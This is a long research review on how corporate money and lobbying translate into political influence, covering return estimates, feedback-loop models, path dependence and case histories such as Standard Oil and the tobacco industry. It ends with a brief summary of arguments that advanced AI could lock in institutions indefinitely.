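The sums are real, but they don't show that a dollar of lobbying generally buys $220 in tax savings. The researchers chose a campaign that had succeeded, and Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor (2009) that nobody knew whether such a return was normal. The calculation also assumes that Congress would not have passed the tax break without lobbying. If the tax break had a 90% chance of passing anyway, the campaign added at most ten percentage points, and the expected return falls to at most $22 per dollar. Large multinationals also have both more foreign profit to bring home and more money for lobbyists, so lobbying and tax savings would rise together even if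 lobbying had no effect. A later analysis, which used statistical methods to reduce this problem, still found that an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings for the median firm.

Studies of lobbying need to include proposals that failed as well as those that passed. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) followed 538 energy proposals through the Congress of 2007–2008, and 45 became law. She tracked individual provisions instead of whole bills because a provision can move from one bill to another. For example, one energy bill would have extended a tax credit for solar power. The bill failed, but Congress later put the extension into the law that bailed out the banks. A study of whole bills would have recorded a defeat for the solar companies, even though they got the extension.

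Kang found that lobbying by all sides combined changed a proposal's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points. A group that spent $3 million without any opposition could raise the chance by only about 1.2 points. But the average proposal was worth more than $500 million to the group that cared about it, so that increase was worth about $6 million, twice what the group spent. After accounting for opponents who lobby back, Kang estimated an average return of between 137% and 152%.

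This explains much of Tullock's puzzle. The puzzle compares the cost of political spending with the full value of a policy, but the spending usually buys only a small change in the odds of getting that policy. The return calculated on that change looks very good rather than impossibly high. A firm can therefore profit from lobbying that has almost no visible effect on policy as a whole.

Kang's figures depend heavily on her model. Firms report their total lobbying spending, but not how much goes to each proposal. She inferred the split by assuming that each group spends on a proposal until another dollar would bring in only one more dollar of expected benefit. Groups that lobby out of habit, or to reassure their members, would not fit this assumption. Kang (2015), in a London School of Economics blog article, also noted that the study leaves out how lobbyists shape the content of legislation.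 Their presence in Washington may also keep some proposals from reaching Congress.

Investors seem to think that lobbying pays. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* examines share prices around the passage of a 2007 law that tightened lobbying rules. Firms that spent more on lobbying relative to their size had larger unexpected falls in share price. This is suggestive at most, because other news could have affected the same firms that week. Still, it contrasts with the lack of any detectable gain from donations.

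### Why the richer side often loses

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues started with 98 randomly selected policy issues instead of a company or a famous law. They asked who wanted what on each issue, how much money each side had, and what had happened four years later. Their evidence included more than 300 interviews with lobbyists and officials, and about 20,000 lobbying reports. Sixty percent of the campaigns had failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

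One reason is that the rich are seldom all on the same side. Leech and colleagues, writing about the same 98 issues, found that businesses had far more money than citizen groups, but that poorer groups often joined coalitions with richer ones, so the two sides' total resources tended to be fairly even. Other assets could also outweigh money. American banks spent decades trying to stop credit unions, which are non-profit lenders owned by their members, from recruiting more widely. Although the banks had one of the best-funded lobbies in Washington, the credit unions usually won, helped by a friendly small-town image and a federal agency whose job was to keep them solvent.

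The other reason is that policy is very hard to change. In 1999 telephone companies began a campaign to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills, introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. They had plenty of money, nearly 100 allied groups and no organised opponents. The House voted for repeal with only two members against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, the president vetoed a spending bill that included the repeal, and by the next session the budget surplus that would have paid for it was gone.

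Baumgartner's team takes these results as evidence that money has much less power than people suppose. However, the team measured who wins attempts to change policy, and existing policy already reflects earlier contests. An industry that won a generous tax rule thirty years ago can lose every campaign for a better one and still keep the rule. A Cato Institute review of the book adds that money ensures a group can take part, while problems that mainly affect the poor rarely reach the congressional agenda. The study randomly sampled issues on which groups were already lobbying, so it could not include those problems. The data are also old. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, returns to the 98 issues to examine whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained ground.

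If policy change is hard, money should be more useful for preventing it than for achieving it. A hypothetical proposal that must pass five stages, with an 80% chance of surviving each, has about a 33% chance of becoming law. A supporter who makes one stage certain raises that overall chance to 41%, while an opponent who halves the chance of surviving one stage lowers it to 16%. In Kang's data, 387 of the 538 energy proposals never reached the floor of either chamber.

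There is some direct evidence for this asymmetry. In 2009 the House passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, but it never became law. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode analysed the lobbying records in *Nature Climate Change*. They found that firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied significantly more effectively than firms that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. This evidence comes from only one bill, which was unusually contested.

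### Do the affluent get their way?

The best-known claim that money rules American politics rests on opinion polls. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent, defined as those at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and whether the change happened within four years.

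The views of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when Gilens and Page analyzed them separately. With all three in one equation, the influence of middle-income citizens fell almost to zero, while the other two kept substantial influence. Governments adopted a change about 45% of the time when four-fifths of the affluent supported it, and 18% of the time when one-fifth did. Many newspapers reported that the United States had become an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not used that word for their own conclusion.

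Omar Bashir's reply, *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), challenged the statistics. The equation explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Middle-income and affluent Americans also mostly want the same policies, so it is hard to separate the two groups' influence with any equation. Bashir simulated data in which he knew each group's true influence and found that the method could greatly understate the influence of middle-income Americans.

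In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed in only 185 of the 1,779 cases in the same data. The affluent got the outcome they preferred in 53% of these and the middle in 47%. That is about 98 wins to 87, which is hardly distinguishable from chance.

Gilens and Page replied that a group can win without having influence. If a government ignored everyone and never changed anything, whichever group opposed a proposal would "win". Two groups that each opposed about half of the disputed proposals would then have equal records and no influence. The middle may likewise get much of what it wants because the affluent happen to want it too. Gilens and Page also objected that many of the 185 disagreements were narrow, with perhaps 48% of one group in favour and 54% of the other, and that larger differences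 in opinion are more informative.

The win rates show that middle-income Americans lose much less often than the headlines implied, but the reply shows why those rates cannot establish who caused the outcomes. The dispute also bears only indirectly on whether money buys policy. A household at the 90th percentile of income is comfortable but usually not a major donor, and Gilens and Page did not observe any spending. Politicians might agree with affluent voters because they are affluent themselves, or because those voters are more likely to turn out.

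The finding about interest groups is more relevant here, but it seems to contradict what Baumgartner's team found. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests how both could be right. Gilens and Page counted only the most powerful groups, whose opposition may be enough to stop a proposal, while Baumgartner's team added up the resources of everyone on each side, which tend to cancel out. On this account, a few established groups have real influence, but a newcomer cannot acquire it just by spending more.

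### What the evidence can bear

The evidence that money buys access is the strongest, because it includes a randomised experiment and a test that separates contacts from expertise. However, a hearing can still end in a refusal. The evidence that lobbying wins valuable details, such as a tax provision that few voters notice, is fairly good. The size of the return is much less certain, since estimates run from a little over 100% to 22,000% and the highest come from a campaign chosen because it succeeded. The direct evidence that money blocks policy is weaker than people often assume. Blocking is consistent with how few proposals survive, with the climate bill and with the failure of even well-funded campaigns to change the status quo, and it is probably where money affects policy most.

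There is much less evidence that the side with more money wins prominent public fights. Opponents mobilise, parties and voters strongly influence legislators, and the rich are often divided. This fits Culpepper's argument that business does best on issues that get little public attention. Nearly all of these studies are American, however, and money could have a different effect in a country with tighter spending limits or weaker courts.

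A firm can profit from buying influence without controlling policy, and the feedback loop depends on that profit. Kang estimates that groups more than recovered their spending from changes in probability too small for observers of Congress to notice.

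## When does influence compound, and when does it level off?

A successful lobbying campaign leaves a firm richer, but its advantage keeps growing only if enough of the new money goes back into influence and earns more there. A high return on lobbying is therefore not enough to create a runaway loop. The share of profit that the firm spends on influence matters just as much, and multiplying the two gives the loop gain:

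loop gain = share of profit spent on influence × extra profit from each dollar spent

Suppose a firm spends 1% of its profit on influence and each dollar spent brings back $20. The return is high, but the gain is only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. If a favourable rule earns the firm an extra dollar, it spends one more cent on influence, which brings in 20 cents. Spending 1% of those 20 cents brings in another 4 cents, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … equals 1/(1 − 0.2), so the total levels off at $1.25.

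Now suppose the firm spends 5% of its profit and each dollar spent brings back $25. The return is only a quarter higher, but the gain is 0.05 × 25 = 1.25. The first dollar produces $1.25, which produces $1.56, and each turn adds more than the last. After ten turns the total, including the first dollar, is about $43, and it keeps growing without limit.

Real companies seem to be much closer to the first case. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2021) found that 84% of the American companies in its data never lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2017. Those that did spent about 0.01% of their revenue on it. If profit is a tenth of revenue, that is 0.1% of profit, so even the 22,000% return on the 2004 tax break, about $220 per dollar of lobbying, would give a gain of only 0.22. These figures leave out state lobbying and the dues that firms pay to trade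 associations. The loop also depends on how much of an additional dollar of profit a firm spends on lobbying, which might be a larger share than it spends of its profit overall. But the true share would have to be several times larger to bring the gain up to one, even at the highest return anyone has estimated.

### Diminishing returns

These calculations also assume that the millionth dollar buys as much influence as the first. It probably buys less, because a sensible firm starts with the cheapest favours and the friendliest officials.

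In another invented example, a firm has a base profit of $100 million and spends 5% of its total profit on influence. Its extra profit, in millions, is 10 times the square root of what it spends. If it never reinvested any extra profit, it would spend $5 million and gain $22.4 million. With reinvestment, it next spends 5% of $122.4 million, and its extra profit rises to $24.7 million. The extra profit settles at $25 million, because 5% of $125 million is $6.25 million and 10 × √6.25 = 25. Reinvesting indefinitely therefore adds only $2.6 million to the $22.4 million the firm would have gained without it.

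The firm still gets a good return, averaging $4 for each dollar it spends. But the last dollar brings in only $2, so the loop gain at that point is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, and the loop barely compounds. The first $10,000 brought in $1 million, so someone who studied only that first campaign would report a return of a hundred to one.

It is also unclear why a firm would spend a fixed share of its profit on politics. A profit-maximizing firm would keep spending until the last dollar brought back exactly one dollar, which in this example happens at $25 million, whether the base profit is $100 million or $1 billion. Once the firm can afford that much, making it richer would not change its political spending. So higher profit leads to more influence only if the firm is short of cash for politics, its managers set budgets by habit, or growth changes what influence is worth to it.

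### What would raise the gain

AI might make influence cheaper, which would raise the level at which the firm's extra profit settles. If the firm earned twice as much from the same spending, or 20 times the square root of its spending instead of 10 times, its extra profit would settle at $56 million, including $11 million from reinvestment.

Larger prizes matter more because they can cancel out diminishing returns. A rule that adds one percentage point to profit margins is worth $1 million to a firm with $100 million in sales and $1 billion to a firm with $100 billion in sales. Suppose the multiplier in the example is a tenth of the firm's total profit instead of a fixed 10. A firm that starts with $100 million in profit still levels off, with about $35 million of extra profit. But if a lucky invention or a merger lifted its total profit above roughly $1.8 billion, it would grow without limit.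 Most firms in an industry could then level off while one giant kept growing. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint, argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and so given technology companies a stronger interest in regulatory capture.

Weaker rivals would raise the gain too. When an opponent lobbies back, part of each side's spending cancels out. If the opponent goes bankrupt or gives up, each dollar the other side spends buys more influence.

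Zingales's "Medici vicious circle" is the corporate version of the loop. He assumes that governments can make or break a company's profits and that large companies have the means to influence governments. By 2015, he notes, some of the largest corporations had more lawyers than the US Justice Department and public relations offices that dwarfed a presidential campaign. But he does not think the circle is inevitable, because it depends on factors such as the media market, the independence of prosecutors and judges, campaign finance laws and the dominant ideology. Several of these affect the price of influence. For example, a bribe costs more where a prosecutor may discover it and a newspaper will report it.

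Zingales concludes that a healthy economy needs a "goldilocks" balance between the power of firms and the power of the state. His theory is verbal, so it gives no measure of how far a country is from losing that balance. Formal models are more definite about what stops the feedback loop, but only because they rest on many more assumptions.

### An elite that buys back its power

Acemoglu and Robinson model a contest between a small elite, such as landowners, and a much larger group of citizens. In each period the stronger side chooses the economic rules, which either leave wages to the market or hold them down for the elite's benefit. It also chooses whether the country will be a democracy in the next period. The elite's power equals its total political spending multiplied by φ, the amount of power each dollar buys. The citizens' power is partly random, because nobody can predict how well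 a large crowd will organise, and in a democracy they get a fixed bonus, η. Citizens could spend money too, but each would gain so little from it that none does, for the reasons Olson gave.

Each member of the elite spends until another dollar would bring only a dollar of expected benefit. When a reform introduces democracy, the bonus η shifts the odds towards the citizens. But the reform changes neither the elite's gain from winning nor the price of de facto power, so it is still worth paying for the old odds. Each member's spending rises by

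η / (φM)

where M is the number of members. If democracy gives the citizens 20 units of power, a dollar buys 2 units, and the elite has ten members, each of them spends one dollar more. The elite then wins exactly as often as it did before the reform. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance.

They offer the American South after the Civil War as an example. Slavery ended and former slaves gained the vote, but planters kept large plantations and cheap labour by restricting workers' movement, taking away the vote and using violence. The region stayed relatively poor until the mid-twentieth century.

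In the model, a moderately stronger democracy can lead the elite to win more often. When η is larger, the elite loses more under democracy, so it spends more to avoid it. The elite can give up spending altogether only when η is large enough, and democracy may then become permanent. In another version, constitutions are harder to change than economic rules, so democracy can last a long time while the elite still sets the wage rules. Acemoglu and Robinson call this "captured democracy".

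The elite fully offsets the power it loses in a democracy only if its money buys as much power there as in a dictatorship and each extra unit of power costs the same as the last. If money buys less power in a democracy, the elite makes up only part of what it lost, so holding power today improves its chances of holding power tomorrow.

This improvement fades, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the elite wins 80% of contests under a dictatorship and 60% under democracy. A win today adds 20 percentage points to its chance of winning the next contest, 4 points to the one after, and less than 1 point to the one after that. That is a loop gain of 0.2, and in the long run the elite wins 75% of the time. With the full offset, the gain is zero because past wins make no difference. The model also leaves out accumulated wealth, since in it the elite can always afford whatever it wants to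 spend. It explains how an advantage can survive a reform much better than it explains how one might compound.

### A policymaker who wants to stay useful

*Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) presents a model of market competition and politics in which an advantage does grow. Two firms compete period after period. The leader has better technology and can improve it one step at a time, at a rising cost. The follower can copy one step for free in any period in which it gets to compete. A self-interested policymaker can set a technical standard that only the leader meets, which gives the leader a monopoly for that period. In return, the leader pays her a fixed share of the extra profit it makes as a monopolist compared with competing.

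At first the two advantages reinforce each other. The leader's better technology makes it possible to write a standard that excludes the follower. While the follower is excluded, it cannot copy the leader's technology, so the leader pulls further ahead. But a leader far enough ahead would beat the follower without protection, so protection is worth little to it, and the policymaker's share of that value is also small.

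Callander and colleagues show that the policymaker eventually lets the follower back in, so that it can catch up and make her protection valuable again. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leader would earn $100 million as a monopolist and $60 million in competition. Protection is worth $40 million, and a policymaker who takes a quarter of that gets $10 million. By spending $10 million on better technology, the leader could raise its monopoly profit to $110 million and its competitive profit to $90 million. Protection would then be worth only $20 million, and the policymaker's share would fall to $5 million. If one year of competition would let the follower catch up enough to bring her share back to $8 million a year, a patient policymaker would give up that year's $5 million.

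The leader expects this, so it doesn't make the improvement. The improvement would cost $10 million. If the leader's protection were guaranteed, that would be worth spending, because its profit after paying the policymaker would rise from $90 million to $105 million. If it would lose its protection by improving, it would earn $90 million in competition and still have to pay the $10 million.

The feedback loop therefore levels off, but it leaves customers with a protected monopolist that has stopped improving, often at a lower level of technology than it would have reached with permanent protection. The outcome gets worse as the policymaker becomes more secure in office, because she then cares more about future payments and is quicker to withdraw protection from a market leader that improves.

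The results change if a follower that has been shut out for long enough gives up for good. To keep the threat of competition alive, the policymaker must let the follower compete from time to time, which makes the leader invest more. The follower eventually leaves anyway, and the leader becomes an advanced monopolist that no longer needs protection and stops paying for it. Callander and colleagues suggest this as one answer to Tullock's question of why there is so little money in politics. It also means that a low lobbying budget is weak evidence that a firm lacks power, since its competitors may already have left the market.

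The limit on the loop depends on a policymaker whom the firm can pay but cannot replace. If the firm could use its profits to choose the next policymaker, nobody would have both the motive and the authority to withdraw its protection. Callander and colleagues note that critics of the big technology companies similarly fear that firms with enough power in one market can overwhelm politics as a whole, but do not include that possibility in their model.

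### When the losers push back

Gary Becker argued that taxpayers limit the influence of the groups they subsidise. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), groups that want subsidies compete with the taxpayers who would fund them. The outcome depends on the size of each group, how efficiently each group produces political pressure, how much additional pressure achieves, and the deadweight cost of taxes and subsidies. A deadweight cost is a loss that no one else gains, as when a tax raises the price of a product and some people stop buying it. When deadweight costs rise, the subsidised group has less reason to press for more and the taxpayers have more reason to resist.

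The waste caused by a transfer usually grows faster than the transfer. If waste grows with the square of the transfer, and a transfer of $20 million wastes $4 million, then one of $40 million wastes $16 million. The increase gives the recipients another $20 million but costs the payers another $32 million. Each further increase costs the payers more for every dollar the recipients gain, so opposition strengthens as the favoured group succeeds. This negative feedback would lower the loop gain just when an advantage had become large.

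Becker's argument resembles Peltzman's, but the restraint comes from rival groups instead of a politician counting votes. Both arguments are weaker when losses are spread thinly over many people, because, as Olson explained, people in that position rarely organise. Becker's restraint should work best when the losers are few and already organised, as when an industry has to buy its materials from a protected monopolist.

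Political resistance is also weaker against favours that waste little. Becker and Mulligan (2003), in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, argue that more efficient taxes or spending programmes reduce the political pressure to hold back government, and so increase total taxes and spending. By the same logic, a company that found a less wasteful way to take money from its customers would meet less resistance.

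*Inefficient Redistribution*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, explains why a group might choose a wasteful favour, even though Becker's theory suggests that groups should want the least wasteful ones they can get. If farmers' political power depends on their numbers, a cash payment they could keep after moving to the city would slowly weaken the farm lobby. A subsidy on crop prices wastes more, but it keeps farmers on the land and attracts new ones, who will support the next subsidy. This feedback works through the number of supporters instead of company profits, and the waste that should provoke taxpayers helps sustain it.

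### Evidence on a full turn

Few studies follow the same companies through the whole loop, from resources to influence to a rule and back to resources. The best statistical evidence covers the first step, from resources to influence. Cowgill and colleagues studied how lobbying changes when companies merge. The effect is hard to predict from theory because it depends on what the companies were lobbying for.

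A merger between two rivals can raise or lower their total lobbying, depending on what they want from the government. If both want a tariff on imports, each hopes the other will pay for the campaign, and a merger removes that incentive to hold back. If each wants a subsidy at the other's expense, a merger ends their spending against each other. Cowgill and colleagues derive formulas for both cases, with two firms merging into a monopoly. If the strength of lobbying relative to the policy's cost to the government is set at 0.2 in both cases, the merger raises total lobbying by about 30% in the tariff case and cuts it by about half in the subsidy case.

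The researchers grouped companies that had merged by 2017 and added up each group's spending before and after its mergers, so that they weren't simply comparing big companies with small ones. The average merger was associated with an increase in lobbying of $74,000 to $106,000 per half-year, about 22% of what merging firms usually spent. The increase was generally larger when the companies were large or in the same industry. The researchers found no sign that spending rose before a merger, as it might if companies were lobbying to get the deal approved. Campaign contributions also rose, by $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, but this result was not statistically significant in every test.

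The researchers assume that the timing of a merger is unrelated to changes in the payoff from political spending, after accounting for revenue and other factors. A new regulation could break that assumption by giving two companies a reason both to merge and to hire lobbyists. Even if mergers caused the whole increase, the study shows only that more concentrated companies spend more on influence, not whether they got better rules or earned more from them. The amounts are also small for companies of this size, so although they suggest a link, they give less reason to think it is strong.

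Research on Italian firms by Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti comes a little closer to the later links. As Callander and colleagues report it, firms that gained market share relied less on innovation and more on political connections to hold their position. The model of the protected leader predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if successful firms ran out of good ideas and had spare money for politics.

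Histories of single companies show more of the feedback loop. AT&T faced many new competitors after its main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and it responded by expanding its network and buying rivals. The government threatened an antitrust case, and the two sides settled in 1913. The settlement was meant to restrain AT&T, but it let the company and the remaining independents swap customers until each had a regional monopoly. AT&T then underinvested for decades, and by the 1970s its networks in New York and other large cities were failing. When it asked for a monopoly on mobile telephone service, the regulator licensed two providers in each area instead. AT&T agreed to be broken up in 1982.

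Callander and colleagues use this history to illustrate their model and don't claim that it matches the model step by step. The East India Company, which kept renewing its monopoly for two centuries, would illustrate a loop with a much higher gain. Historians write about both companies because they became powerful, so we can't use them to estimate how often a favoured firm's advantage fades unnoticed.

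A full turn of AT&T's loop took decades, while detailed American lobbying data begin only in 1999. The data also have gaps, since money that a company gives to a trade association shows up as the association's lobbying. The last link, how much a rule returned to a company, is the hardest to measure because nobody observes what the company would have earned without the rule. Errors also multiply along the loop. If the share of profit spent and the return on it could each be half or twice the best estimate, the loop gain could be anywhere from a quarter of its best estimate to four times it. With a best estimate of 0.4, the gain could be as low as 0.1, where the advantage soon levels off, or as high as 1.6, where it grows without limit.

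## Why are rules hard to reverse once an interest has won them?

A favourable rule is worth more to a firm the longer it lasts. If a rule costs $5 million to win and brings in $2 million a year, the firm loses $1 million if opponents repeal it after two years, but gains $55 million if it lasts for thirty. Some rules survive long after the people who fought for them have died or lost their influence. Political scientists often explain this by path dependence, a process in which early events make it increasingly hard to change course later.

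### Early draws and late draws

Pierson's urn starts with one red ball and one black, and every draw adds another ball of the colour drawn. At the outset, all long-run shares of red are equally likely. If the first ball drawn is red, the chance that red ends up in the majority rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and after three reds in a row it is 15/16. If the urn had started with 500 balls of each colour, three reds in a row would raise the chance only to about 54%.

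An interest group's efforts have much more effect while a rule is still taking shape than they do later, so the group has good reason to act early. Railway builders faced a similar choice over gauge, the distance between the rails. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic-history site EH.net, new lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred another. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes a review of Douglas Puffert's history of railway gauge. The review suggests that the people involved understood this and tried to manipulate early choices to lock in the gauge they wanted.

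The urn is only a rough guide to politics. It can settle at any mixture, whereas Pierson suspects that a model with just two possible outcomes is closer to most social processes. Nothing in the urn makes a path hard to leave, either. To explain that difficulty, Pierson draws on the economist Brian Arthur, who studied why people stay with a technology. They have paid to set it up, they have learned to use it, it works better when others use it too, and they expect others to go on using it. Pierson argues that the same reasons apply to laws and political organisations.

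### Why politics is harder to correct than a market

A citizen who dislikes a law must still obey it, and can change it only together with many other people. By contrast, an employee with a bad boss can leave, and an inventor with a better product can sell it without asking the makers of the old one. A political campaign that finishes second usually gets nothing, so people hesitate to join one until they expect others to join, and a new campaign can fail simply because nobody thinks it will succeed.

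Firms also train staff, sign contracts and buy equipment to suit the existing rules, and a change in the rules would make some of that investment worthless. Pierson borrows the economist Douglass North's example that where the rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. They then have a reason to defend those rules.

When people in authority use it to gain more power, the imbalance also becomes harder to see. If the sides are about equally powerful, the winners have to overrule the losers openly. Once the gap is wide enough, the weaker side stops making proposals it expects to fail. A lack of dispute over an old rule is therefore poor evidence that everyone accepts it.

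Politics is also opaque. A company's profits fall when it chooses badly, but voters have no single number they can use to tell whether a telecoms law has failed or which clause is to blame. People also tend to absorb evidence that fits their political beliefs and filter out the rest.

Politicians have little reason to make up for these weaknesses, because the drawbacks of switching to a better rule come early and the benefits often arrive after the next election. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, refused to use political capital on the long-term finances of Social Security, the state pension, which he said would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Lawmakers also deliberately make rules hard to change. Because they know their opponents may soon hold office, they write procedures that restrict everyone, including themselves.

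Governments can sometimes get everyone to switch at once, as Britain's did with metric units. Pierson considers this a modest exception, since the change was easy as long as everyone made it together. His article gives good reasons to expect positive feedback in politics, but it does not measure how often such feedback occurs.

### How a rule acquires defenders

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) explains more exactly why the status quo survives. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change it. Suppose an industry pays a 10% tax, and changing the rate requires the consent of a lower house that wants 20%, an upper house that wants 12% and a president who wants 5%. The president refuses any increase and both houses refuse any cut, so the rate stays at 10%. Any other rate between 5% and 20% would also be stuck. A fourth veto player who wanted 15% would make no difference,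 but one who wanted 30% would extend the range of stuck rates to 30%.

Reformers need all three veto players to agree before they can raise the industry's low rate, so the industry can keep it with the support of just one. The same vetoes would also have made the low rate hard to win. A country where one body decides everything may grant favours more easily, but it can also withdraw them more easily.

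Some policies create new supporters after lawmakers pass them. In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), Pierson argued that policies give people resources and incentives to organise, and change how they understand their own interests. Policies can also become harder to replace over time. When today's workers pay for today's pensioners, for example, switching to private savings would make one generation pay for both its parents' pensions and its own. This problem grows as a pension scheme matures. In the 1980s the Thatcher government cut back Britain's earnings-related state pension, which had started only in 1978, while the much older American system largely withstood the Reagan administration's attempts to cut it.

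Business privileges can acquire defenders in a similar way, even after the original winners have sold them. Gordon Tullock called this the "transitional gains trap" in 1975. Suppose a scarce licence brings its owner an extra $1,000 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, a buyer will pay about $20,000 for it and then earn only an ordinary return. The first owner has taken the whole gain, but repeal would cost the new one $20,000. American tobacco quotas worked this way. From the 1930s, they limited who could grow the crop and how much. Congress ended them in 2004 only with a buyout of about $10 billion for quota owners and growers.

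### Change without repeal

A rule can also serve an interest because nobody updates it. Jacob Hacker, writing about American social policy in 2004, used the term "drift" for a change in a policy's effect that happens because circumstances change while the policy stays the same. For example, the federal minimum wage reached $7.25 an hour in 2009, and Congress had still not raised it fifteen years later. Prices had risen by about 46%, so the same wage bought almost a third less. Employers who wanted cheaper labour did not need to win a vote to cut the minimum wage, since blocking an increase had the same effect.

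James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen gave a wider theory of such changes in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). They expect the usual form of change to depend on how easily defenders of the old rule can veto a new one, and on how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing the old rule.

| | Little freedom to interpret | Much freedom to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong vetoes** | Layering: reformers add new rules beside the old | Drift: the old rule stays, but its effect changes |
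| **Weak vetoes** | Displacement: a new rule replaces the old | Conversion: people put the old rule to a new use |

Real cases do not always fit one cell, but the scheme is a useful warning against judging stability by the text of a law. An industry can lose most of the value of a favourable statute when officials enforce it differently, even if the text stays the same. It can also gain a great deal from a statute its opponents wrote.

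### Is harmful lock-in common?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, think people are far too quick to see lock-in. They accept that choices persist, but distinguish harmless persistence from error. A factory may keep the same power system for decades because it was a good choice. Another may regret its system, but only because of something nobody could have known at the time. Neither is a market failure. The strong claim about lock-in is that people stay on an inferior path even though a better one is known and feasible, and Liebowitz and Margolis find no good evidence of this in private markets.

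Liebowitz and Margolis mainly dispute the story of the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David had argued that typists were stuck with an inferior layout, and repeated a claim that retraining on a rival layout would pay for itself within ten days. They reply that if an alternative were that much better, someone could profit by switching people to it.

That is a good objection to stories about keyboards, but it is weaker against stories about laws because, as Pierson points out, nobody can patent a better electoral system or raise venture capital to build one. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves write that "less is known" outside markets. They add that in law, where judges follow precedent, the absence of path dependence has seemed to need a special argument.

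Their demand for a feasible alternative is still useful in politics. The tobacco quotas may have been wasteful, but ending them required $10 billion and a coalition to pass the buyout. A critic who ignores these requirements will exaggerate how much better things could have been.

A rule may also last without path dependence, because the same firms are strong enough to win the same fight every year. In that case, the rule would collapse as soon as they ran out of money. A path-dependent rule would survive because others have adapted to it or because repeal needs too many votes. The two explanations call for different remedies, but historical records are often not enough to tell them apart.

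### How two strong industries lost

In the 1880s Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining. The Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal antitrust law, outlawed monopolisation but at first changed little. After the Ohio Supreme Court ordered the company's Ohio branch to leave the trust that ran the group, the owners eventually reorganised under a New Jersey law that let one corporation hold shares in others. In 1895 the US Supreme Court let the sugar trust keep control of nearly all the country's sugar refining because it held that manufacturing was not interstate commerce. In 1908 the Court applied the Sherman Act to a union boycott, a use that few of the act's supporters had in mind.

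The arrangement broke down because Standard Oil had injured people who could fight back. Independent producers and refiners had far more at stake than ordinary buyers of lamp oil. Texas and Missouri brought their own cases, so the company could not protect itself by winning over officials in one place. Ida Tarbell's articles and a federal investigation exposed its secret deals with railways, and President Theodore Roosevelt's administration was willing to sue. New oil fields had helped rivals grow, cutting Standard's share of refining to roughly two-thirds by the time the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. Standard's shareholders kept stakes in all 34 successor companies, which soon rose in value and made John D. Rockefeller richer.

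The cigarette companies held off strict regulation for longer. In 1964 the Surgeon General, the government's chief public-health doctor, reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress then required a mild warning on packets but temporarily stopped the Federal Trade Commission from requiring one in advertisements. A 1970 law banned cigarette advertising on television and radio but barred states from regulating other cigarette advertising on health grounds. (Some AI companies have sought federal laws that would override state rules in a similar way.) For about four decades the industry also defeated smokers' lawsuits, often by arguing that the smokers had chosen the risk.

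Federal law still left cities and states free to ban smoking in workplaces and restaurants. Campaigners for these bans could point to evidence, endorsed by the Surgeon General in 1986, that second-hand smoke harmed people who had never chosen to smoke. In 1994 leaked company papers showed that executives had long known about addiction and disease. States then sued to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. They had money and lawyers, and juries could not blame them for smoking. Liggett, the smallest of the major manufacturers, was the first to settle, in 1996. Two years later the other large companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 12% in the early 2020s.

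Even this defeat produced some new feedback. The settlement payments depend on cigarette sales, so state budgets came to rely partly on the industry's survival. States also required manufacturers that had not joined the settlement to put money in escrow, which protected the large companies from cheaper competitors.

These two cases show that an entrenched industry can lose, but people remember them because the losses were so large. We therefore cannot infer from them what share of favourable rules is ever reversed. Both losses also took decades and depended on courts, states or rivals that the industry did not control.

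### Could AI make a regime last indefinitely?

Some AI safety researchers argue that advanced AI could remove the usual causes of political change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this case in detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. With AGI, they argue, people could store complex values without losing any detail and build institutions that pursue them faithfully. Such an institution could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers backed it.

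Finnveden and his co-authors mostly argue that this is feasible and say little about how likely it is. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill says it is reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have effects of this kind. Both works count a feature of society as locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out. This definition covers the case of a ruler who could change course but never will.

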